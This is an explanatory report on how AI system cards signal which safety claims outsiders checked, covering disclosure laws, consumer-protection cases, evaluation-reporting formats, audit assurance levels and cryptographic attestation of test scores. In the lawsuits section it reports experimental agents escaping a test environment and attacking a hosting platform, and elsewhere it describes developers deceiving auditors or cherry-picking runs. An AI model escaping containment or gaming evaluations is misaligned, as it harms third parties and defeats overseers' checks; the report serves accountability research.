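The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises two exemptions. The company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. If it uses no outside evaluator, it has to justify this in the Model Report. In California, it could simply state that no outsider took part.

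Under the first exemption, whether two models are similarly safe depends partly on whether they perform comparably on benchmarks, which the developer may have run itself. An unverified benchmark result could therefore be the reason that the developer's other claims go unverified.

The main weakness for readers of system cards is that the Model Report goes to a regulator rather than the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes this as a key difference from California, where the report is public. The Code asks signatories to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A company might therefore explain to the regulator why no outsider tested a model's hacking skills but leave the subject out of the system card that customers read.

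### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act hasn't taken effect yet. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and developers must comply from 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law on outside testing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, lists among the required disclosures a summary of catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement in them. A system card again suffices, and companies can redact trade secrets and other sensitive material if they justify doing so. The same sentence in a card would probably satisfy both states' requirements on outside testing.

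New York requires more than California in the safety framework, a separate document that a large developer publishes for all its models. California requires the framework to describe the company's approach to matters such as using outside evaluators, while New York requires it to do so "in detail", according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A detailed description could tell readers how a company generally chooses testers and what access it gives them, but not which scores in a particular card the testers checked.

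New York also considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. The original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors and report every year to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

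All these laws address outside testing of the assessment as a whole, not of individual claims. Older disclosure rules are more specific about what an outside review covers. A supplement company must link its disclaimer to each claim that the FDA hasn't evaluated, and an auditor must state that the audit opinion doesn't cover the rest of an annual report.

### How true statements can mislead under consumer law

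Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, though a bill is pending (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Much therefore depends on general consumer law, which is older than SB 53 and in one way stricter.

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC judges the overall impression the advertisement leaves as well as each sentence. Good faith is no defence, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

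In the best-known example, Kraft advertised in the 1980s that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk, and stressed how much calcium children need. The statement about milk was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 1992. The court rejected Kraft's argument that the FTC should have surveyed consumers first, because the implied claim was clear enough from the advertisements themselves.

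FTC policy also requires a company that advertises a level of support for its claims, as in "tests prove", to have at least that much support. The FTC can consider an advertisement deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so a regulator could take seriously an error rate like the 22% among Hodge's students who read the unaudited letter on paper.

### Lawsuits over AI companies' claims

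Regulators have already used consumer law to challenge the test results AI companies report. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put the figure at 53% for general writing. A year earlier, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the very low error rates the company had reported for software that summarises hospital records. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. Both cases ended in settlements about whether a number was right, and neither dealt with whether a tester's name had made other claims look checked.

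The suits against OpenAI concern safety more directly. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous advice (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Texas sued in October under its own consumer protection law (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, is the most relevant to system cards because it challenges what OpenAI told the public about its testing. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments.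 OpenAI's reply, as Barmann quotes it, says that the suit singles the company out for a challenge every major lab has identified, but doesn't address whether the assurances were accurate.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that other laws forbid, so SB 53 could still come up in the case. But KQED reported that the July attack fell outside SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires injury, death or a catastrophe.

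A win for California would show that a company's statements about its own testing can break consumer law. It wouldn't settle whether a card can mislead by placing outside results beside unchecked ones, because the complaint's introduction is about assurances that the state says were themselves wrong.

### When a system card counts as advertising

Advertisements are short and meant to sell, while a system card can run to hundreds of pages, many of them about the model's faults, and its readers include researchers and regulators. The FTC judges a message aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. A safety researcher might know to look for the notice on page 13, but a small business choosing a chatbot probably wouldn't, and neither would most people who see one chart from the card on a company's launch page.

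Companies might also argue that a system card isn't advertising. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2002 from Nike, which had answered criticism of its Asian factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. The court held that these could count as commercial speech, which consumer law can regulate, because a business was making factual statements about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The case settled before any court decided whether the statements were misleading. A system card describes the company's own product, so the same reasoning seems to apply, although a court might hesitate to treat state-required risk disclosures as advertising.

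### One card under each rule

Suppose a large company releases a model called Larch with an 80-page system card. Every statement in the card is true.

| Page | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northgate, an independent laboratory, tested Larch before release | Northgate spent a week on one subject |
| 9 | Larch gives little help with making biological weapons | Northgate's test |
| 14 | The risk that Larch carries out a catastrophic cyberattack is low | The company's own tests |
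| 31 | Larch rates male and female job applicants equally | The company's own test |
| 52 | Northgate carried out one of the company's nine risk assessments | The company's records |

The sentence on page 52 satisfies the item on outside evaluators in California's SB 53, and would satisfy New York's. Without that sentence, the card would probably violate SB 53, because page 1 discloses Northgate's involvement but not its extent. Neither state requires the company to move the sentence to page 1 or repeat it beside the cyber claim.

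California's attorney general could argue that page 1 makes the cyber claim misleading. The company would point to page 52 and plead good faith, and I think it would probably win. The state would have a much better case if page 14 read "following independent testing, we judge the cyber risk to be low", since that wording would link Northgate to a conclusion it never examined. The claim about job applicants would fall outside SB 53 even if it were false.

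If the company had signed the European Code, it would have to explain to the AI Office why no outsider had tested Larch's hacking capabilities, unless an exemption applied and the company could justify relying on it. The Code is the only one of the three rules under which the missing test is itself a problem, but it would not require the company to change the public card.

Consumer law would matter most once the company advertised. Its launch page might read "Independently tested for safety" above the claims about cyberattacks and job applicants. A regulator could show that page to one group of customers and a copy without the headline to another, then ask both who had tested Larch for hacking. If 35% of the first group and 20% of the second wrongly named an outsider, the headline would have raised the share of wrong answers by 15 percentage points. The comparison group matters because some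 customers, like many of Sheldon's participants, would assume an outside check even without the headline.

The company could avoid most of this risk by writing "Northgate tested only whether Larch helps with biological weapons" on page 1 and on the launch page. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Code leave that choice to the company.

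## Reporting formats and audit levels that show who checked what

The choice that disclosure laws leave to companies is partly a design problem. Some research groups have designed labels for single scores, and others have developed ways to describe or grade a whole audit.

### How Evaluation Cards label a score

*Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 format that gives the source of each score in plain language, is also a working website run by the EvalEval Coalition, a volunteer network of researchers from many institutions. The site's software collects results that developers, leaderboards and outside testers have already published, so nobody has to fill in a form.

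Each record lists the model, the benchmark, the score and the organisation that reported it. One field gives the evaluator's relationship to the model, such as "first party" (the developer), "third party" (an outsider) or "collaborative". Another shows whether the score comes from a test run or from a document. Others give the test settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

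The software also traces what a score measures. In the paper's example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is the model's accuracy on one section of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The site calculates four signals from these fields. The reproducibility signal flags a result if any setting needed to rerun the test is missing. Completeness is the share of the 28 fields describing the benchmark that are filled in. The comparability signal flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5% of the scale. Provenance covers who reported the score, whether anyone else reported one, and which risks the benchmark relates to. Only provenance directly concerns who checked a claim, and it relies on evaluators to describe their own relationship to the developer.

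### What the collected scores reveal

In June 2026 the database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 by another count in the same paper). For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of all scores, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test.

Developers disclosed less than outsiders. For the 180 combinations where both had reported results, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. Readers can compare a developer's score with an outsider's only for these 180, which are about one in 277 of the combinations in the database.

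The paper gives two rates of disagreement, counting scores as different if they were more than 5% of the scale apart. The rate was 7.2% among combinations that several parties had reported, and 51.9% among the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric. The first rate is probably so low because many of those combinations had no common metric to compare. The second is more useful for judging whether a second test would give a similar score, although testers don't choose at random which tests to repeat.

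Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks and 15.1% of results on benchmarks for AI agents. Many safety claims in system cards are based on private tests that outsiders can't run, so the low safety figure is only partly reassuring.

By November, the EvalEval Coalition's homepage, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, covered 134,652 scores, 92% of them from third parties. The share of scores with a missing setting had fallen to 78%. Developers may have become more open, but the coalition may also have added better-documented sources or changed which settings it counts.

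### What a reader sees for GPT-5

In June, the page for OpenAI's GPT-5 listed 213 results on 118 benchmarks, from 19 organisations. It labelled 27 results as OpenAI's own and 186 (87%) as third-party. A setting was missing for 202 of the 213 results. The site's plain-language view shows a gap like this as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

OpenAI had reported results on at most 27 of the 118 benchmarks, so most of the outside results had no OpenAI score to confirm. The 87% is therefore not the share of OpenAI's claims that outsiders had checked. For some of OpenAI's own results, including one on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, nobody else had reported a score. The 87% also covers only the results that the coalition has collected in the database, which don't include everything OpenAI has published.

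Three organisations had reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, with results ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, the site's summary view shows only the median of all reported results for each benchmark. Readers have to switch to the researcher view to see the range and the source of each score.

Since the summary view is the default, many readers will see only the median. Suppose a developer reports 90% on some benchmark and an outsider reports 80%. The median is 85%, which neither of them measured. The site would then merge the two kinds of result where readers could learn most from seeing them separately. Showing the developer's score beside the median of outside scores would solve this.

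The EvalEval Coalition handles gaps more carefully. Its *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains that a blank means "not reported" and that the site never fills one with an estimate. Its *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* warns companies that a category with only their own results will look like a "visible blind spot". But the coalition tells readers to treat an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer deliberately didn't make. That goes too far, since a setting can be missing because a leaderboard dropped it or the software never found it.

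### Audit Cards, EvalCards and STREAM

A "third party" tag identifies the kind of tester but not the conditions of the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reports on AI audits explain who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their methods. A developer could include this information in a section of its system card.

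The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on leading models for how fully they covered each subject. A full account earned 2 points, a minimal one earned 1, and no account earned 0. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors had evaluated, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid.

Seven of the reports came from outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute), and all seven scored zero on integrity. The scores measure disclosure, not conduct, so a zero doesn't mean the testers had conflicts of interest. But the reports contained little to support readers' trust in them as independent. METR's more recent reviews usually state the terms it worked under.

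Staufer and colleagues give full marks to a report that openly states that nobody reviewed its methods and explains why. This is a good rule because it rewards a company for disclosing a gap, but it applies only where there was an audit. If no auditor examined a developer's claim, the claim has no audit card, and the reader has to notice that one is missing.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards, proposes a short summary of a model's evaluations. The summary includes a block for third-party risk assessments, with the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link. The researchers filled in cards for three models and entered "N.A" in this block on all three.

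The researchers use "N.A" for information that wasn't publicly available, so a reader can't tell whether no outsider had assessed the model or the researchers had found no record of an assessment. The benchmark scores have no field for who ran the test. The card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 lists 13 scores without showing who produced any of them.

The sample cards have one column for "zero-shot" scores, where the prompt includes no worked examples, and another for "alternative prompting". When Dhar and colleagues couldn't find out how Google had prompted Gemini, they put the scores in the second column. A reader would naturally assume that the tests had used alternative prompting. A column for outside checks could mislead in the same way if it had no option for "unknown".

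*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out 28 reporting criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. It covers only tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and aims to give outsiders enough detail to judge a test's quality. Following the checklist makes an outside check possible but doesn't show that one took place, because a developer can follow it for a test that no outsider has seen.

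| Format | What it describes | How a result with no outside check appears | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Each score | Tagged "first party", with gaps shown as "not reported" | Public website that the coalition fills itself |
| Audit Cards | An audit and the people behind it | No card, because there was no audit | Researchers scored 20 existing reports |
| EvalCards | One model's evaluations | Score unmarked; separate third-party block reads "N.A" | Three sample cards by the researchers |
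| STREAM | A chemical or biological test | Full details of the test, which don't amount to a check | Researchers compared it with three existing reports |

There is little sign that AI companies have adopted any of these. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports with STREAM, but the reports predate the standard. *Evaluation Cards* describes most earlier formats as proposals on paper, and its team plans to link to audit cards once somebody has implemented them. The team is promoting a competing format, but one member, Anka Reuel, also co-wrote *Audit Cards* and should know if anyone were using that format. The coalition is working on integration with Hugging Face, which could show its labels to many more readers.

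### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits of AI companies on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditors see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditors see | What they should catch | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, used from outside; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Most of what the company tells them |
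| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the models' inner workings; test logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | That the areas they didn't sample are similar, and that nobody is deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and use of computing power, over several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
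| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat |

In the invented example, a developer's model refused 92% of 500 dangerous chemistry requests. At AAL-1, auditors might send the model their own requests and read the developer's account of its test. At AAL-2, they could rerun the test, search the logs for runs with worse results, and confirm that customers get the same model. At AAL-3, they would also learn whether the developer's own staff were using a version that refused nothing. At AAL-4, their findings should hold even if the developer had tried to forge the records.

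Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so they are partly judging their own organisation, though not in a flattering way. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

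The levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well protected but never examine a riskier internal model. Or the company might loosen a filter a week after the audit ends. An AAL-1 audit rules out few such errors, and its conclusions go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want conclusions to lapse automatically when the model or its safeguards change.

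Two of its other recommendations would help readers of system cards. An audit report should state its level, its scope and anything it left out. A company that publishes only a summary should attach the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. Such a confirmation would make it easier to rely on Anthropic's statement that METR's findings were "consistent with" its own assessment.

### The cost to developers

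Companies have a poor record of doing this work voluntarily. *Evaluation Cards* notes that manual forms duplicate effort already spent on system cards and have never caught on widely. Collecting results automatically avoids the forms, but software can't collect what nobody published, which is why so many of the settings fields are empty.

Competing formats add to the burden, because a company could spend a lot of time describing the same test in several ways. STREAM's 28 criteria differ from the 28 fields of Evaluation Cards. Government institutes are writing guidance too, such as the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI Safety Institute.

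Stating who ran and who checked each test is the easiest part of reporting. Adding the test settings would often take one more line. Some developers give government institutes many details of their evaluations in private, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out, so the information exists in a usable form. Publishing all of it could be dangerous when the test questions concern weapons, but a company can name the checker without publishing the questions.

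Audits cost far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's heaviest duties, the top AAL-1 figure is about 0.12% of revenue. A start-up with a capable model might not be able to afford it.

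### What a "third party" mark can hide

Third-party results can also be wrong or badly documented. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 76.4% for the open model QwQ-32B on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while a leaderboard run by Hugging Face reported 12.0%. The two may have used different prompts or scoring rules, but a reader who saw only one score, marked "third party", would have had no reason to doubt it.

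The mark also doesn't show whether the tester depends on the company. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They add that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers can't look into the relationship.

A fuller label could fix much of this. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and restrictions on publication. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. A label for the invented laboratory Northgate might read "Northgate's own test, one week, paid by the developer, which could edit the text". That is short enough to print beside a score, and readers would learn much more from it than from "externally tested".

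### One grade for many claims

An audit level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A single level is easy to print on a launch page, but a customer who sees "AAL-3" on a product may well take it for a safety rating.

The level also describes the audit as a whole. If a card reports 30 tests and auditors working at AAL-2 rerun four of them, "Audited at AAL-2" would be true, but a reader might think all 30 had been rerun. Real audits also don't always fit one level. METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic lasted months, like an AAL-2 audit, but lacked the access to models that even AAL-1 typically includes.

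Grading each topic separately, as accountants sometimes do, would be more accurate but harder to read. Sheldon's participants often misjudged the checking of just four emissions figures, and a system card has far more claims. A sensible compromise might be to print the audit level only beside the results the auditors examined, not on the cover.

The scores on Evaluation Cards carry a similar risk, which their creators call "safetywashing". A company could present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only documentation. To discourage this, the coalition gives no letter grades or pass marks. But a badge near the top of each model's page shows the share of scores with a documented setup, such as "36%, 14 / 39 reported", and a hurried reader may treat it as a grade.

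### Have readers tried them?

No experiment seems to have tested whether the four formats or the assurance levels let readers tell who checked what. The evidence for Evaluation Cards is interviews with 12 specialists, whom the team recruited through its own contacts. The interview questions didn't test whether the specialists could tell a developer's score from an outsider's. The team plans further user studies.

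Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts about reporting practices. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their format has not yet been shown to be useful. They propose giving people short and detailed versions of a card and measuring whether those people can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims.

Two findings are reasons to run such tests before companies adopt a design. Green ticks lowered the credibility of a clothing company's report, and students in a study by Bhaskar and colleagues put too much confidence in limited assurance. AAL-1 is also called limited assurance.

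Researchers could start with the GPT-5 page. They could randomly assign people to its summary or researcher view, then ask which scores came from OpenAI and how much they believed each one. If people made more mistakes with the summary view, the coalition could change the default without asking developers for new information.

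## Cryptographic proof that a reported test was run

A provenance label is only as reliable as whoever fills it in, but cryptography could give readers something they can check themselves. Alongside a score, a developer would publish a small file that it could have produced only if a particular test had given that score on a particular model. Researchers have built working versions, mostly for models much smaller than those that leading companies describe in system cards.

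### Hashes, signatures and enclaves

To check a claim such as "model M scored 82% on test T", a reader first needs to know which model and which test the developer means. A *hash* can identify both. It is a short string that a public formula calculates from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a model of many gigabytes into 64 characters. Changing one digit in the model gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the model, so a company can publish the hash and keep the model secret.

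A *digital signature* shows who vouches for a message. The signer uses a secret key to calculate the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone later changes a score in the message from 82% to 92%, the check fails. But the developer's own signature would prove only that the developer made the claim, which readers of a system card already know.

The signature therefore has to come from something the developer doesn't control. A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip holds a secret key that the owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip hashes the program's code. It can then use the key to sign a record of this hash and the program's results.

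### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete audit around such a chip. It is meant for cases where the developer won't hand over the model and the auditor won't hand over the test, for fear that the developer will train on the questions. The audit works like this:

1. The enclave starts a program whose code is public. The chip signs a record of the program's hash and a new encryption key.
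2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the public code.
3. The developer encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it. The auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring code.
4. The program decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a closed-off area where the scoring code can't tamper with the record.
5. The chip signs a record of the hashes and one overall result, and the program publishes it in a public log.
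6. A reader checks the signature and compares the record with the system card.

If the card gives 82% and the record gives 79%, the card is wrong. If they match, the reader still has to find out whether the tested model is the one the company offers to the public. To check this, Schnabl and colleagues add another stage in which the company also runs its public service in an enclave. The program stops if the model's hash differs from the audited model's hash, and the chip signs a record linking each answer to the audited model and its score.

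Tinfoil (2026), a company that promotes this approach, calls the arrangement a "verifiable clean room".

### What the prototype ran and what it cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), toxic output (ToxicChat) and text summarisation. The enclaves had little memory and no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models, so the researchers compressed the model by storing each parameter, a number learned in training, in only four bits.

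The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that ratio matches its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61). The enclave roughly doubled that price, and the rest of the increase comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times with enclaves that include GPUs.

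The compressed model also scored lower on MMLU, at 51.4% compared with 58.9% for the full model. This gap matters because the design lets a developer have the compressed version audited and then offer the full version to the public. An enclave can prove that the compressed version was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

### Signed model cards

An earlier system, *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea directly to model cards. An enclave runs a short program that measures the model, for example by counting its correct answers. The program writes its result in the format that model cards already use, and the chip signs it. The reader's software checks each signed fragment against a list of approved programs and the kinds of statement each may make, then joins the valid fragments into a card.

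Fragments can cover accuracy, fairness between groups, the make-up of the training data, and the training itself. Each fragment identifies the model by its hash, so a reader can connect them. For example, a training fragment and an accuracy fragment with the same model hash show that the model trained on that data has that accuracy.

The largest model Duddu and colleagues tried had 14.7 million parameters. One accuracy test took 109 minutes, and hashing and signing added 0.14 seconds. The 0.14 seconds doesn't include the overhead of running the test in an enclave.

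*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, handles language models. It combines an Intel enclave with an Nvidia GPU that has its own secure mode. Running Llama-3.1-8B through all 57 subjects of MMLU took less than nine minutes. Across three models and two benchmarks, hashing and signing added 0.1% to 11% to the running time, again compared with a machine already in secure mode.

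Producing the signed record now adds little overhead, and the main limit is the size of the model. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in the memory of a single GPU, which was 94 gigabytes on their machine. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that holds at most 47 billion parameters. They suggest compressing larger models, which can bring back the problem of auditing one version and selling another.

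### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics, whereas an enclave requires readers to trust the company that made the chip. The proof shows that a calculation with a secret input gave a stated result, without revealing the input. For a test score, the secret input is the model's parameters.

Roughly, software first rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of simple equations. The developer's computer fills in the numbers and encodes them as polynomials, so that all the equations hold only if two of the polynomials are identical. The checker compares these two at one randomly chosen point. Different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if *d* is ten million and there are about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false calculation will pass less than once in 10⁶⁹ attempts. The encoding also keeps the checker from learning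 the model's parameters.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses cryptographic proofs to verify test scores. Each proof includes a hash of the model's parameters, so the developer can't switch models between questions without being detected. The developer can publish the proofs for all the answers, or add another proof that reveals only the total score.

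Making the proofs was extremely slow. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, the method needed 9.4 million equations and a 219-gigabyte key file. One proof took 46 minutes to make and less than three seconds to check. Since each token of output needs its own proof, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions one at a time would have taken 16 days.

Newer methods are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a proof on the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 with a method called zkLLM. By November 2026, *Sable* (2026) had cut the time to between 16 and 24 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a test of 500 questions with 200 tokens each would take about half an hour to prove. With 50,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the proof would take five to seven days, assuming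 the speed didn't fall with longer texts.

*Sable* gains some of its speed from better hardware, and it doesn't yet guarantee that the parameters stay secret. FlashProve, another system in its comparison, keeps them secret and is about as fast per parameter the model uses. Proofs are still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

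| System | Largest model tested on a benchmark or in a proof | Cost | What readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 1.1 million parameters (250,000 for a language model) | 46 minutes per proof for the language model | The mathematics and its initial set-up |
| Duddu and colleagues | 14.7 million | Up to 0.35% more time, in an enclave | Intel |
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times the price of a GPU | Amazon |
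| Chantasantitam and colleagues | 8 billion | 0.1–11% more time, in secure mode | Intel and Nvidia |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | 16–24 milliseconds per token | The mathematics |

The initial set-up in the first row creates public starting values from random numbers that somebody must then destroy, because anyone who kept them could undermine the proofs. South and colleagues use starting values that many people contributed to, which are safe as long as at least one contributor was honest.

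### Forged records

A more practical weakness of enclaves is that an attacker can extract the chip's signing key and forge records with it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit* (a separate proposal despite its name), cites an attack called TEE.fail that does this by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000.

A developer that keeps the machine in its own building would have a motive and an opportunity to do this. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party, such as a cloud provider with no stake in the result, to host the machine. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that a signed record does not protect against a company that controls the whole signing system.

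Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each reader can choose which record to trust. But a flaw in any of those enclaves could leak the model or the test.

### Use by AI companies

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the nonprofit OpenMined describes a small pilot it ran with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and the team tested it in a secure Nvidia GPU on biology questions that the institute hosted. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined announces a test of a commercial model with its PySyft software. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's secrets.

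Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that none of the three vendors examined on this point cryptographically signs its evaluation results. Ansari classes signed evaluations as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away. Ansari deliberately rates each method on the assumption that the company is uncooperative, which is when readers most need proof. For a company that wants to cooperate, the estimate seems too pessimistic, since *PAL\*M* already runs on hardware anyone can buy.

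### Model M scored 82% on test T

Suppose test T has 500 questions and the system card comes with a valid record from an enclave. If the chip is sound and a competent person has read the public program, the record shows that this program ran T on model M and counted 410 correct answers. That rules out an invented score, a copying error and a result from another model. The record gives readers about as much assurance as an outsider's rerun, but it leaves four questions open.

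South and colleagues concede that a proof that a test was run is only as useful as the test itself. If the scoring code counts every answer containing "sorry" as a refusal, a model that apologises and then explains how to make a poison will be scored as refusing, and the chip will sign that score. When the auditor keeps the test secret, the public sees only its hash and can't check it for such mistakes.

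**Was T in the training data?** A developer could train M on the 500 questions and still get a valid record. In principle, a training record like Laminator's could tie M to a hashed collection of data, and another enclave program could search that collection for the questions. A search for exact matches would miss reworded copies. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of training across many machines to future work, but companies train their leading models on many thousands of GPUs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports zero-knowledge proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters, in about two minutes plus preparation, but each proof covers only a 512-token sample.

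**Is the tested model the one customers use?** *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* finds that the identifying data companies now send with answers doesn't show that the model stays the same. Schnabl and colleagues propose signed answers that would show this. South and colleagues suggest a check that needs less computation, in which customers challenge the company to prove that the tested model could have produced a particular answer. This check is weaker because the company could have produced the answer with another model and used the tested model only for the proof. Even if the company uses the tested model, the model's hash doesn't cover separate safety filters, which the company can change at any time.

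A genuine record of a test run doesn't show whether the developer left out worse runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so scores vary between runs. Suppose M has a 78% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. A single run would score 82% or higher in less than 2% of cases, but the best of 40 runs would do so about half the time. All 40 records would be genuine, and the developer could publish only the best one. Imamura notes that a good result doesn't mean that "no audit ever failed", and advises readers to decide in advance which audits they require.

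Publishing a plan beforehand would help with the last problem. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a funding agency puts the hashes of the approved model and instructions in a public log before any evaluation starts. A developer could do the same for M and T and promise a single run. But the developer could still rehearse on ordinary computers until it found the settings that gave the best score, without the log recording it. Keeping T secret until the official run would prevent rehearsal, but would also stop the public from judging whether T is any good.

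### How people might read a "proven" badge

If a system card made 100 claims and four had signed records, software could identify those four without error and list the other 96 as claims without a record. It could also show exactly which model, test and program each record covers. For a machine, these records would define the assurance boundary more precisely than an auditor's prose.

Readers of the card would see whatever the developer chose to display, most likely a badge. No one seems to have run an experiment on such badges for AI test results, so what follows is inferred from how people read other marks.

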